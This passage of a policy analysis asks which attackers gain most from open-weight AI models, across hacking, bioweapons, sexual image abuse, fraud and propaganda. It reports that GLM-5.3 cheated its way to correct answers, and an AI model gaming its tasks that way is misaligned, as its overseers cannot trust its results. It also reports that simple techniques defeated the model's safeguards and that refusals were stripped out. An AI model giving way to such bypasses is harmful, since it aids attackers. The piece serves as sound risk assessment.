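The attackers Anthropic worries about in connection with new kinds of weapon include "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In such a team, one person could plan, another do the laboratory work and a third buy equipment. None of the novices could divide the work this way. A trial with individual biologists would measure only part of that advantage.

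### Newer models and laboratory robots

Both laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may not have some of the weaknesses that held novices back. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, including the design of DNA fragments. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' average score on one of these design tasks rose from 17% without models to 78% with them. Novices in a new laboratory trial might therefore waste less time on wrong sequences, but they would still have to do the work by hand.

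Robots could take over some of that work. In ABC-Bench, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. In *LabApprentice*, a November 2026 study, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments while people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to the first edition, warns that partial automation could spread specialised skills that used to be a barrier to weapons development.

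For now, automation may help moderately resourced groups more than novices, because a robot costs money and someone has to install it, load it and notice when it goes wrong. If remote laboratories become cheap and easy to rent, novices could avoid some of these problems, but the laboratory's owner could check what they were making.

A future trial could find a much larger effect on novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They presumably thought that other obstacles would remain, or that much of the risk comes from people who aren't novices.

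### Would open weights make the difference?

Hong and colleagues used closed models in the 2025 laboratory trial, but without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of how much an equally capable open model would help a novice who otherwise had only the internet. Open weights would add less for a novice who could also get useful help from a closed model.

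Safeguards did little to slow the novices in the computer-based study either. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards, so open models of the same quality would have helped them little more than the closed ones they already had.

Closed models may now be harder to misuse, since Anthropic uses classifiers that check biological requests in real time. If closed models become hard to misuse, a novice or a gang would gain more from an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests suggest that open models can nearly match closed ones on written laboratory questions. The evidence so far suggests that open models would give novices better plans, but that most novices still couldn't carry them out.

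*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues at the Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first attack might happen. In an interview with Pazzanese (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026), Casper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

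This prediction is about the model, so an attack by either a lone novice or an organised group would fit it. It also treats a poorly safeguarded closed model as a realistic substitute for open weights. A billion dollars in damage would count as a major event, so the first one could be a cyberattack, which requires no laboratory skills.

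## What do moderately resourced attackers gain from holding the weights?

A ransomware gang or hacking contractor can usually get some use out of a closed model through a false account, a stolen key or a well-worded request, so open weights help it only if they offer something more. With its own copy of a model, the group can work without the developer logging its requests or closing its account. It can also retrain the model for its own purposes, and it pays for computing hardware instead of for each request.

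### Bans and logs

Account bans may be the smaller problem. Suppose a gang's false accounts last ten days on average, and each new one takes two days to set up. The gang then has access for ten days out of every twelve. Holding the weights would give it access on all twelve, only a fifth more working time.

A provider's logs can do attackers more damage. When Anthropic caught the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, it could see what the group had done and warn the victims. In June 2026, about a week after Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such logs had restrained attackers. Discovery would expose their methods, goals and targets, even if they kept finding new accounts and talked the models into helping.

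Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed this risk because it was the first open-weight model widely considered capable of working independently for long stretches. He expects attackers to use such models to run teams of hacking agents, write malware, find unknown flaws and carry on long romance and investment scams with little supervision.

Saxe gives no direct evidence that logs had deterred attackers, and many seem to have accepted the risk, since Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking in a year. A reader commented under the essay that DeepSeek's open V4 models were already powerful, yet attackers hadn't adopted them as they had Claude Code. If logs were the main obstacle, attackers should have switched to V4. The reader suspects that large models are too hard to set up, and that renting them from another company would expose attackers to monitoring again.

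The ability to retrain a model could matter as much as privacy. Saxe thinks it would be trivial to train GLM-5.2 to agree to any request. In a later essay, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he adds that extra training in attack skills can make an open model more useful to attackers than a closed one. An established gang is better placed than a novice to do this training because it may have records of past break-ins and ransom negotiations to use.

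The same essay gives a reason to think that moderately resourced attackers would gain only a little. Saxe writes that a skilled, well-resourced team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional means. If so, a model would mainly save such a team time, or let it attack more victims. That could still be worth a lot to a ransomware gang, whose income depends on how many companies it can attack.

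### How far behind are the open models?

A private model helps an attacker only if it is good enough for the job. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

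The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing programs without their source code, and breaking ciphers. The easiest would suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

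The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack that AISI had used before. The attack takes place on a network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even at release.

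This could explain why attackers showed little interest in V4. It was good at short tasks but couldn't sustain the long attacks they were using Claude Code for.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because the next step was too hard or because it lost track of a long job. The networks had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than they appear.

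The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), finding the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 but significantly worse than the strongest closed models. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two private companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at security investigations and finding flaws.

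CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. An attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose may therefore not need to remove the safeguards.

Better open models soon followed. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it reached step 17 of the corporate attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never achieved full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

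Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and the company wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models tested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

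The scores below are from ExploitBench. Each of its 41 tasks gives a model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, together with the patch that fixes it. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

| Model | Who can use it | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, since June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, since July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
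| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, since August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Customers | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Customers | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57% | CAISI |

These comparisons are approximate because the testers used different set-ups. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24% in the joint assessment. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than its testers did.

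Anthropic's tests support Z.ai's high score for GLM-5.3. The model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model nearly matched it at writing exploits in under five months.

GLM-5.3 does less well at complete attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as cheating. An agent like that needs supervision from someone who can tell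 a real result from a false one, which gives skilled groups an advantage over novices.

GLM-5.3 changed a gang's options more than its scores alone would indicate. In June, a gang could run GLM-5.2 privately or use a stronger closed model whose provider kept logs. By September, it could download GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had never offered to the general public. Stronger models were on sale, but they had safeguards that made them harder to misuse.

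The gain from any one release was brief, though. K3 overtook GLM-5.2 after about six weeks, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 about a month later. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private, gangs would still have had a better open model by the end of July. Several companies, in more than one country, would have had to keep their models private to deny gangs the capability for much longer.

### What running one takes

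Saxe says a group could run GLM-5.2 on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". The chips have enough memory for this if each parameter is stored in one byte. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, so the weights would take up 744 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1,488 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. CAISI used the one-byte version, which is apparently also what Z.ai runs for its customers.

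Renting eight H200 chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, at an illustrative price of $3 an hour each. Buying them would cost $240,000 at an illustrative $30,000 each, plus the cost of the rest of the server, electricity and cooling.

Zhang's hypothetical criminal group, with between $50,000 and $1 million, could rent the hardware for at least a few weeks and perhaps for years. The graduate researcher, with under $1,000, would run out of money in less than two days. Hardware costs alone would therefore produce the rising side of the inverted U, at least for a model of this size.

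K3 needs far more. Moonshot recommends 64 chips, which would cost about $140,000 a month at the same price per chip. But GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A gang that set up a server for GLM-5.2 in June could presumably use the same server in August to run GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking.

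Running a private server saves money only if the group uses it heavily. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised price and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A group paying $17,500 a month for its own server would have to do about 380 such runs a month, or nearly 13 a day, to beat Z.ai's price, and one server might not be able to handle that many. Most gangs with a private server would be paying extra for secrecy.

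A group that rents chips also gives up some secrecy. The cloud company has payment records and could help the police find the machine, but it has less reason than a model's developer to examine what customers ask the model. To avoid both companies, the group has to buy chips and find somewhere to keep them.

Someone also has to install the model, keep it running and connect it to hacking tools. One or two competent engineers could probably do this. It is little extra work for a gang that already maintains malware and servers, but harder for an armed group or a fraud ring with no technical staff.

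After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed to practical obstacles like these in response to critics of open weights. 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises his argument that downloading the weights isn't enough to match a model's real-world performance, because users also need computing power and the tools to run it.

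Lambert's point is a good reason to doubt that open weights turn everyone into a hacker, but it applies much less to a gang with a budget and engineers. If most people are held back by a lack of computing power and tools, the groups that have both stand to gain the most. Lambert's general defence of open weights therefore supports the claim that they mainly help moderately resourced attackers. The lack of tools is also becoming less of an obstacle as ready-made hacking agents, like those the NCSC saw in 2026, provide more of them.

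Some evidence suggests that skill is still scarce among attackers. In June 2026, before K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware and exploit code researchers had found in real attacks wasn't very good. He thought attackers wanted to use AI on a huge scale but didn't yet have the skill to do it.

### Smaller and cheaper models

Most of these costs disappear if a model that runs on cheap hardware can do the job. One way to get such a model is to compress a large one. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, which two H200s could hold. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with eight in the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested. Compression this severe usually makes a model worse, so a gang's compressed copy would probably score lower than the table shows.

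The other way is to use a smaller model from the start, such as Flash, Z.ai's lighter version of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, Flash put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to a September 2026 summary by Le Fil IA, a French AI news site. That price is for Z.ai's own servers, where the company could keep a record, so running the attack privately might cost more or less. Still, the result suggests that some serious attacks no longer require the largest models.

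Low prices also let attackers try again. CyberScoop's *AI's ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes research by the security company XBOW on cheaper models, both open and closed. By August 2026, these models could do most of the moderately complicated jobs they had struggled with six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that with more time they can overtake a more expensive model.

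K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. But repetition doesn't help with something a model can never do, and that may be true of full takeovers, which K3 didn't achieve in any of 41 tasks.

Failure also has worse consequences for attackers on real networks than it did in the UK AISI / CAISI evaluation. A failed attempt on a bank may set off an alarm and make the next attempt harder. A ransomware gang can avoid this by trying a different company each time, but a spy agency that wants one ministry's files can't switch targets. To do this, the gang needs a long list of possible victims, some way into their networks and staff to handle the attacks that succeed. An established gang is more likely to have all of these than a novice.

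CyberScoop points out that attackers also tend not to care about collateral damage from their agents. A gang can therefore run a cheap, clumsy model without the paid supervision that a legitimate security tester needs.

### Selling access to novices

The hardware barrier protects against novices only if every attacker has to run their own model. One gang could rent a server, remove the model's refusals and sell access to others. If 100 buyers shared a server that rents for $17,500 a month, each would pay $175 a month, and none would need to know how it worked. Saxe expects this kind of black market to form around open models, as it already has around malware, stolen passwords and access to hacked networks.

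Parts of the market already exist. Axios reports that criminals buy purpose-built malicious models, prompts that get round safeguards, and stolen keys to closed models. The NCSC has also seen attackers using illegally resold access to closed models. But these reports don't show how many buyers there are or how well the products work, and neither identifies a seller offering GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3.

Open weights could even put some sellers out of business, because someone with suitable hardware no longer has to pay for a model without safeguards. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools. According to Le Fil IA, copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed were already circulating by the end of September.

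Buyers without hardware would still need someone to host the model, and a criminal host can read their requests, steal the passwords they paste in, or hand everything to the police after a raid. Saxe thinks open weights solved the problem of a provider logging attackers' requests, but these buyers would still face it because the seller keeps the logs. Careful groups therefore have a reason to run their own server, though careless novices may not mind the risk.

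Resale would shrink the difference between novices and moderately resourced attackers, but not remove it. In the formula from the worked example, a packaged hacking agent raises the novice's q, because the buyer gets the seller's skill along with the model. If it raised q from 0.1 to 0.4, the novice's gain would be 0.38, still below the gang's 0.519. The formula leaves out the money the gang would earn from the sale, because it only covers what an attacker can do with the model.

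Such markets also make it hard to say who has benefited. If a contractor sells an open model to 500 novices and they attack 500 small firms, the novices did the damage, but only because a moderately resourced group put the model within their reach.

### Which models have organised groups used?

Few publicly reported incidents clearly involve an organised group using an open-weight model. When investigators or journalists identified the model, it was usually closed.

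Outside computer crime, the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram fits the definition of a moderately resourced attacker because it has money, people and an organisation but no means of training a model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the group's fighters use mostly closed AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. If closed models already give the group most of the help it wants, open weights can't add much.

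This case is useful because the evidence didn't come only from companies reporting on their own customers. Black Basta's leaked chats about ChatGPT are useful for the same reason, and they support the same conclusion. But they predate GLM-5.2, so they can't show what a gang would choose now.

The evidence for open models is vaguer. In August 2026, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But an open-source agent is the software that directs a model, and that model can often be a closed one. The attack also wouldn't be evidence about gangs if a state was behind it.

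There is clearer evidence that criminals are interested. Baker told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to get round its restrictions, while others simply told it they wanted to protect their company. Talk on a forum doesn't show that anyone used the model in an attack. OpenAI saw a similar burst of discussion about GPT-2 that came to nothing, though GLM-5.2 is far more capable.

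The best-documented switch from closed models to GLM-5.2 was made by a defender, Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open weights. The company was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. A gang that meets the same refusals has the same reason to switch, but it won't publicly report doing so.

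### Lambert's reassessment

On October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco notes that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Lambert concluded that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but the world would have been more or less fine. He also said that people who warned of disaster from open weights had made a falsifiable prediction that looked likely to be wrong.

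Later that month, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his earlier post but is nervous about it, and points out that he isn't a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a period in which the software industry will have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He writes that the chaos has so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

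The PHP flaws are weak evidence about open weights in either direction. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that researchers had found them during audits with OpenAI and Google models, so this is a case of defenders using closed models. Disclosing a flaw is also different from using it in an attack.

But once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this skill, since it gives the model both the flaw and the fix. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on it as GLM-5.2.

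To see why speed matters, suppose a million computers have a flaw and the number still unpatched halves every week. A gang that takes two weeks to write an exploit can attack 250,000 of them. If a model cuts the time to one day, the gang can attack about 906,000, more than three and a half times as many. A state team that could already write the exploit in a day gains nothing from the model in this example. A novice could also write the exploit with the model, but might have no way to reach so many computers or make money from them.

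Epoch AI tried something similar in a study of GLM-5.3 and unpatched software. Lambert reports that its researchers used the model to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer if the visitor simply opened the page in Firefox. Epoch AI is a research group, not a team of professional hackers, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a competent organisation can do with the model.

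Lambert uses the study to argue that an exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the website. That is an obstacle for a beginner but routine for a gang that already sends phishing emails or controls hacked websites. The exploit may have been the hard part for such a gang.

The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is also only limited reassurance, because if a gang runs the model privately, no developer has logs that connect the model to the attack, and investigators may see only the damage. They would still notice a large rise in ransomware or data theft, whatever caused it. The NCSC noticed a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began just after Z.ai published the weights, but those attackers were using both open models and resold access to closed ones. Servers seized from gangs, or another leak like Black Basta's, could show whether they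 chose open or closed models.

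## Does the pattern hold for fraud, propaganda and sexual image abuse?

Ransomware attacks and weapons both require many skills and resources besides a model, which makes them favourable cases for the inverted U. Other harms require much less. Faking a sexual image of someone takes little more than a photo and a computer. Fraud requires victims and a way to receive their money, and propaganda requires an audience. If complementary skills and resources decide who gains most, the curve should peak at a different level of attacker resources for each of these harms.

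### Sexual images of real people

Before image models, making a convincing fake took skill with photo-editing or face-swapping software. Few people could do it, and they mainly targeted female celebrities, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a step-change, because people without technical skill could now misuse them too.

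An image model needs at least one picture of a private individual to depict them. One common method is to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts the model's output. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer computer can be enough to train one. Cui and colleagues note that some newer open video models can turn a single photo into a short clip.

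Many users download models that other people have trained instead of training their own. By the end of 2024, one model-sharing site hosted more than 34,000 models designed to depict particular people. Only 2,804 users had uploaded them, but others had downloaded them almost 15 million times, or more than 5,000 times per uploader. Hawkins and colleagues can't tell how many downloads led to sexual images. The site banned such images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what their models were for.

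Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one board on the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Models from the open Stable Diffusion family made about 42% of the images, and Wan, an open video model, made about two thirds of the videos. The 42% figure relies on a commercial detector's estimate of which model made each image. It also covers only one family of models, so open models' total share may be higher.

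Ordinary people were the targets in 56% of the fakes, compared with about 5% in earlier studies. Part of the difference arises because a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets. But we would also expect a difference like this if people with no special skill had begun making or requesting images of people they know.

Offenders' reasons for choosing open models are better documented for child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds these images online and gets them removed. In IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts describe open models as offenders' "tool of choice" because the models run privately and without moderation. Offenders on some dark-web forums advise each other not to use cloud services, fearing that a company could keep their data and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services.

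Saxe had no direct evidence that providers' logs restrain hackers, but there is some that they restrain people who commit sexual image abuse. These offenders avoid closed models even though the IWF estimates that open ones are several months behind, so open weights give them something they can't get by using a closed model under a false account.

Open video models also spread quickly among offenders. IWF identified 13 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that the open video models released that year may have contributed, though the count also depends on where IWF's analysts look. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025.

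A closed model can still cause great harm if its safeguards are weak. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's closed model, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. The figures aren't directly comparable, since "sexualised" covers milder images and the board is only one site. But they show that open weights add little for someone who doesn't fear detection when a closed tool will produce what they want. Unlike the developer of an open model, xAI can still tighten the safeguards.

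### Are the people who make them novices?

Some of the makers are quite skilled. IWF writes that many of the images it sees come from powerful hardware and complex workflows that take months to master, and that there is still a market for people who can produce high-quality material. On the 4chan board, a small core of producers answered requests from everyone else, and the busiest made 780 items. Cloud tools are easier for beginners than open models, which users have to install.

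However, these producers are mostly individuals with a good computer and a lot of practice, like the skilled researcher with no money in Zhang's grid, so they aren't moderately resourced attackers in the claim's sense. They also give much of their work away, so a person with no skill can post a photo on the board and get a fake back, going from no capability to nearly all of it. The same is true of someone who uses an undressing website. Cui and colleagues cite an audit of 20 such sites, which needed only an uploaded photo and a click.

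The best evidence that beginners do a lot of harm comes from schools. In South Korea in 2024, people shared thousands of sexual deepfakes of victims at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to IWF. IWF doesn't identify the models they used, so the case shows that beginners gain from AI but not how much open weights added.

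Organised sellers do profit. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an estimate that undressing apps form an economy of more than $36 million. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found one group of 668 models whose makers advertised custom work and had completed 914 commissions. But these sellers earn income by giving their customers the ability to abuse someone, so capacity for harm grows most among novices here.

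That gain also lasts. On eight sites, Wang and colleagues counted 23,947 image models whose makers advertised uses the sites prohibit or restrict. Most were for sexual content, though many also infringed copyright. About 12% of the models remained available elsewhere after their original site banned them. When one site banned models of real people in April 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another. The original developers can do little about it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that watermarks can help developers trace images that people share, but not images that people make and keep in private.

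Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual image abuse in 2024, and later evidence supports them. The gain is high for people with almost no skill or money, and more resources add little to it, so the evidence doesn't support an inverted U. A state could make better fakes than a teenager, but it could have made them in other ways for decades.

### Fraud

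A fraudster has to reach victims, persuade them, receive their money and move it before a bank freezes the account. A language model helps mainly with persuasion. It can write fluent messages in many languages and keep hundreds of conversations going at once. It can't supply a network of bank accounts, although it might help someone recruit the people who open them.

The step that limits each fraudster therefore decides who gains. In this invented example, a model lets a lone fraudster and a scam operation each persuade five times as many victims:

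| Per month | Lone fraudster | Scam operation |
|---|---|---|
| Victims persuaded without a model | 2 | 200 |
| Victims persuaded with a model | 10 | 1,000 |
| Payments it can move before banks step in | 3 | 600 |
| Completed frauds without a model | 2 | 200 |
| Completed frauds with a model | 3 | 600 |

The lone fraudster goes from two completed frauds a month to three, while the operation goes from 200 to 600. Both could persuade far more people than before, but the lone fraudster runs out of ways to collect the money almost immediately.

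Real scam operations have far more labour than any individual. In 2023 the UN human rights office reported that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working in online scams under duress. A model could let the operators handle many more victims, or reach victims whose languages their workers don't speak. But the operators may not save much money by replacing workers they barely pay.

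Lone fraudsters may also gain more than this example implies. In 2024, the NCSC forecast that less-skilled attackers would get the biggest uplift in phishing and deception, though from a low base. Someone who can't write a believable message might complete no frauds without a model and three with one. Some frauds are also much simpler to cash in. For example, someone who tricks victims into sending gift-card codes doesn't need a network of bank accounts.

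Nobody appears to have measured whether AI helps organised fraudsters more than lone ones. The argument that it does is based on what fraud requires, not on a trial like RAND's.

The case that open weights in particular help fraudsters is weaker still, because closed models are good substitutes. A flirtatious reply or a notice about a delayed parcel looks harmless, so a closed model will usually write it. The higher price of a closed model won't deter a fraudster who expects to steal hundreds of dollars either. At the prices in AISI's estimate, a scam conversation of 20,000 tokens would cost about one cent with GLM-5.2 and two cents with Claude Opus.

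Open weights should matter more to large scam operations than to individual scammers. The developer of a hosted model is more likely to notice thousands of similar romance scams running at once than a single one, and a ban would stop all of them. A large operation also has enough work to keep its own server busy, while most hacking gangs probably don't.

Some criminals already sell AI services that use models without safeguards, and even novices can buy them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 212 cases of malicious AI services. These services wrote phishing emails, built phishing websites and produced attack code. The researchers identified eight language models behind them. Some services used uncensored models, which people often make by altering legitimate ones, and open models are the easiest to alter.

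Among kinds of fraud, open weights probably help sexual blackmail most. An image model can produce a fake intimate picture of the victim, so the blackmailer no longer needs a real one. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite figures on financial blackmail of children in which 11% of reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images. Working safeguards on a closed model would block these images. But the blackmailer still has to collect payment, which gives organised groups an advantage they lack in other image abuse.

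### Propaganda and the CopyCop network

Fake news was one of the main worries about GPT-2 in 2019. Producing good text now costs almost nothing, but the people who publish it still have to find readers.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is the best-documented propaganda operation that runs its own open models. In early 2024, it used AI to copy, translate and slant articles from real news outlets, and published more than 19,000 a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

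*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, traces the CopyCop network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. Dougan works with a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which reportedly helped pay for the servers that run the language models. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new CopyCop websites between January and September 2025, including the network's first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

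Recorded Future thinks CopyCop uses one of two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, each with eight billion parameters. Dougan has talked about using an uncensored Llama model, and a television interview showed a script that starts software for running models locally. One published article also included a stray message from the model, giving a training cutoff date that roughly matches Llama's. The evidence for a self-hosted open model is strong, but Recorded Future partly guessed the exact version based on which ones are most popular.

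Dougan wanted the weights for two reasons. No Western company could then refuse the work or cut the network off, and he could change the model's slant. In January 2025 he complained that Western models were biased against Russia's point of view, and he asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one on.

The model also caused problems. CopyCop published some articles with the model's own comments still attached, such as a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary" or a comment that the text to be rewritten was unclear. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. A better closed model would probably have made fewer of these mistakes, so CopyCop seems to have given up some quality for control.

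### Did anyone read it?

The AI-written articles seem to have had few readers. In June 2024, Recorded Future found that CopyCop's new AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media. A year later, it looked at 35 new sites aimed at Americans and found that only six had carried CopyCop's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were still republishing rewritten news.

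Some of that is deliberate. CopyCop fills its sites with ordinary-looking articles to make them resemble real news outlets, then uses a few of the sites to publish a fabricated story. These stories come with forged documents, deepfakes or fake whistleblowers, and friendly influencers share them.

CopyCop's stories reach people. Recorded Future rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for a story that stays within a single community on one platform, to six, for one that prompts a policy response or poses a risk of violence. The stories routinely reach three or four, meaning they spread across several platforms or into the mainstream media. At least one has reached five, meaning celebrities or other prominent people repeated it.

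The influencers, the forgeries and the choice of story probably account for most of this reach. Recorded Future believes another Russian network, Portal Kombat, produces more content than CopyCop, yet it singles out CopyCop for how consistently its stories reach a wider audience. The open model generated the background articles and made it cheaper to add languages. Recorded Future calls CopyCop's recent changes in method, including the self-hosted models, only marginal improvements.

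CopyCop is close to the kind of attacker the claim describes. It is a small contractor with some money, some technical skill and an existing way to distribute its work, but it couldn't train its own model. An individual could run the same Llama model on a gaming computer and publish thousands of articles, but wouldn't have CopyCop's influencers to spread them.

But the case gives the claim only modest support. The contractor gained control and convenience, with little sign of greater reach. A state also benefited, because the GRU helped pay for the operation and Russia wanted its results. As with criminal gangs that work for governments, it is hard to say whether this is a gain for moderately resourced attackers or for the best-resourced ones. And a single network can't show how many other propagandists use open models, or how many use closed ones and get caught.

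### The peak in five kinds of harm

This table adds hacking and biological weapons, and separates attacks on neglected systems from attacks on well-defended ones. The harms are in rough order of how much an attacker needs besides a model.

| Harm | Main complement | Main substitute for open weights | Who appears to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image abuse | A photo and a home computer | Closed tools with weak safeguards | Novices |
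| Hacking neglected systems | A ready-made hacking agent | Stolen or false accounts with closed models | Novices, if they can run the model |
| Fraud | Payment routes and labour | Cheap closed models | Probably organised scam operations |
| Propaganda | Distribution and an audience | Closed models and human writers | Probably contractors with an existing network, but only slightly |
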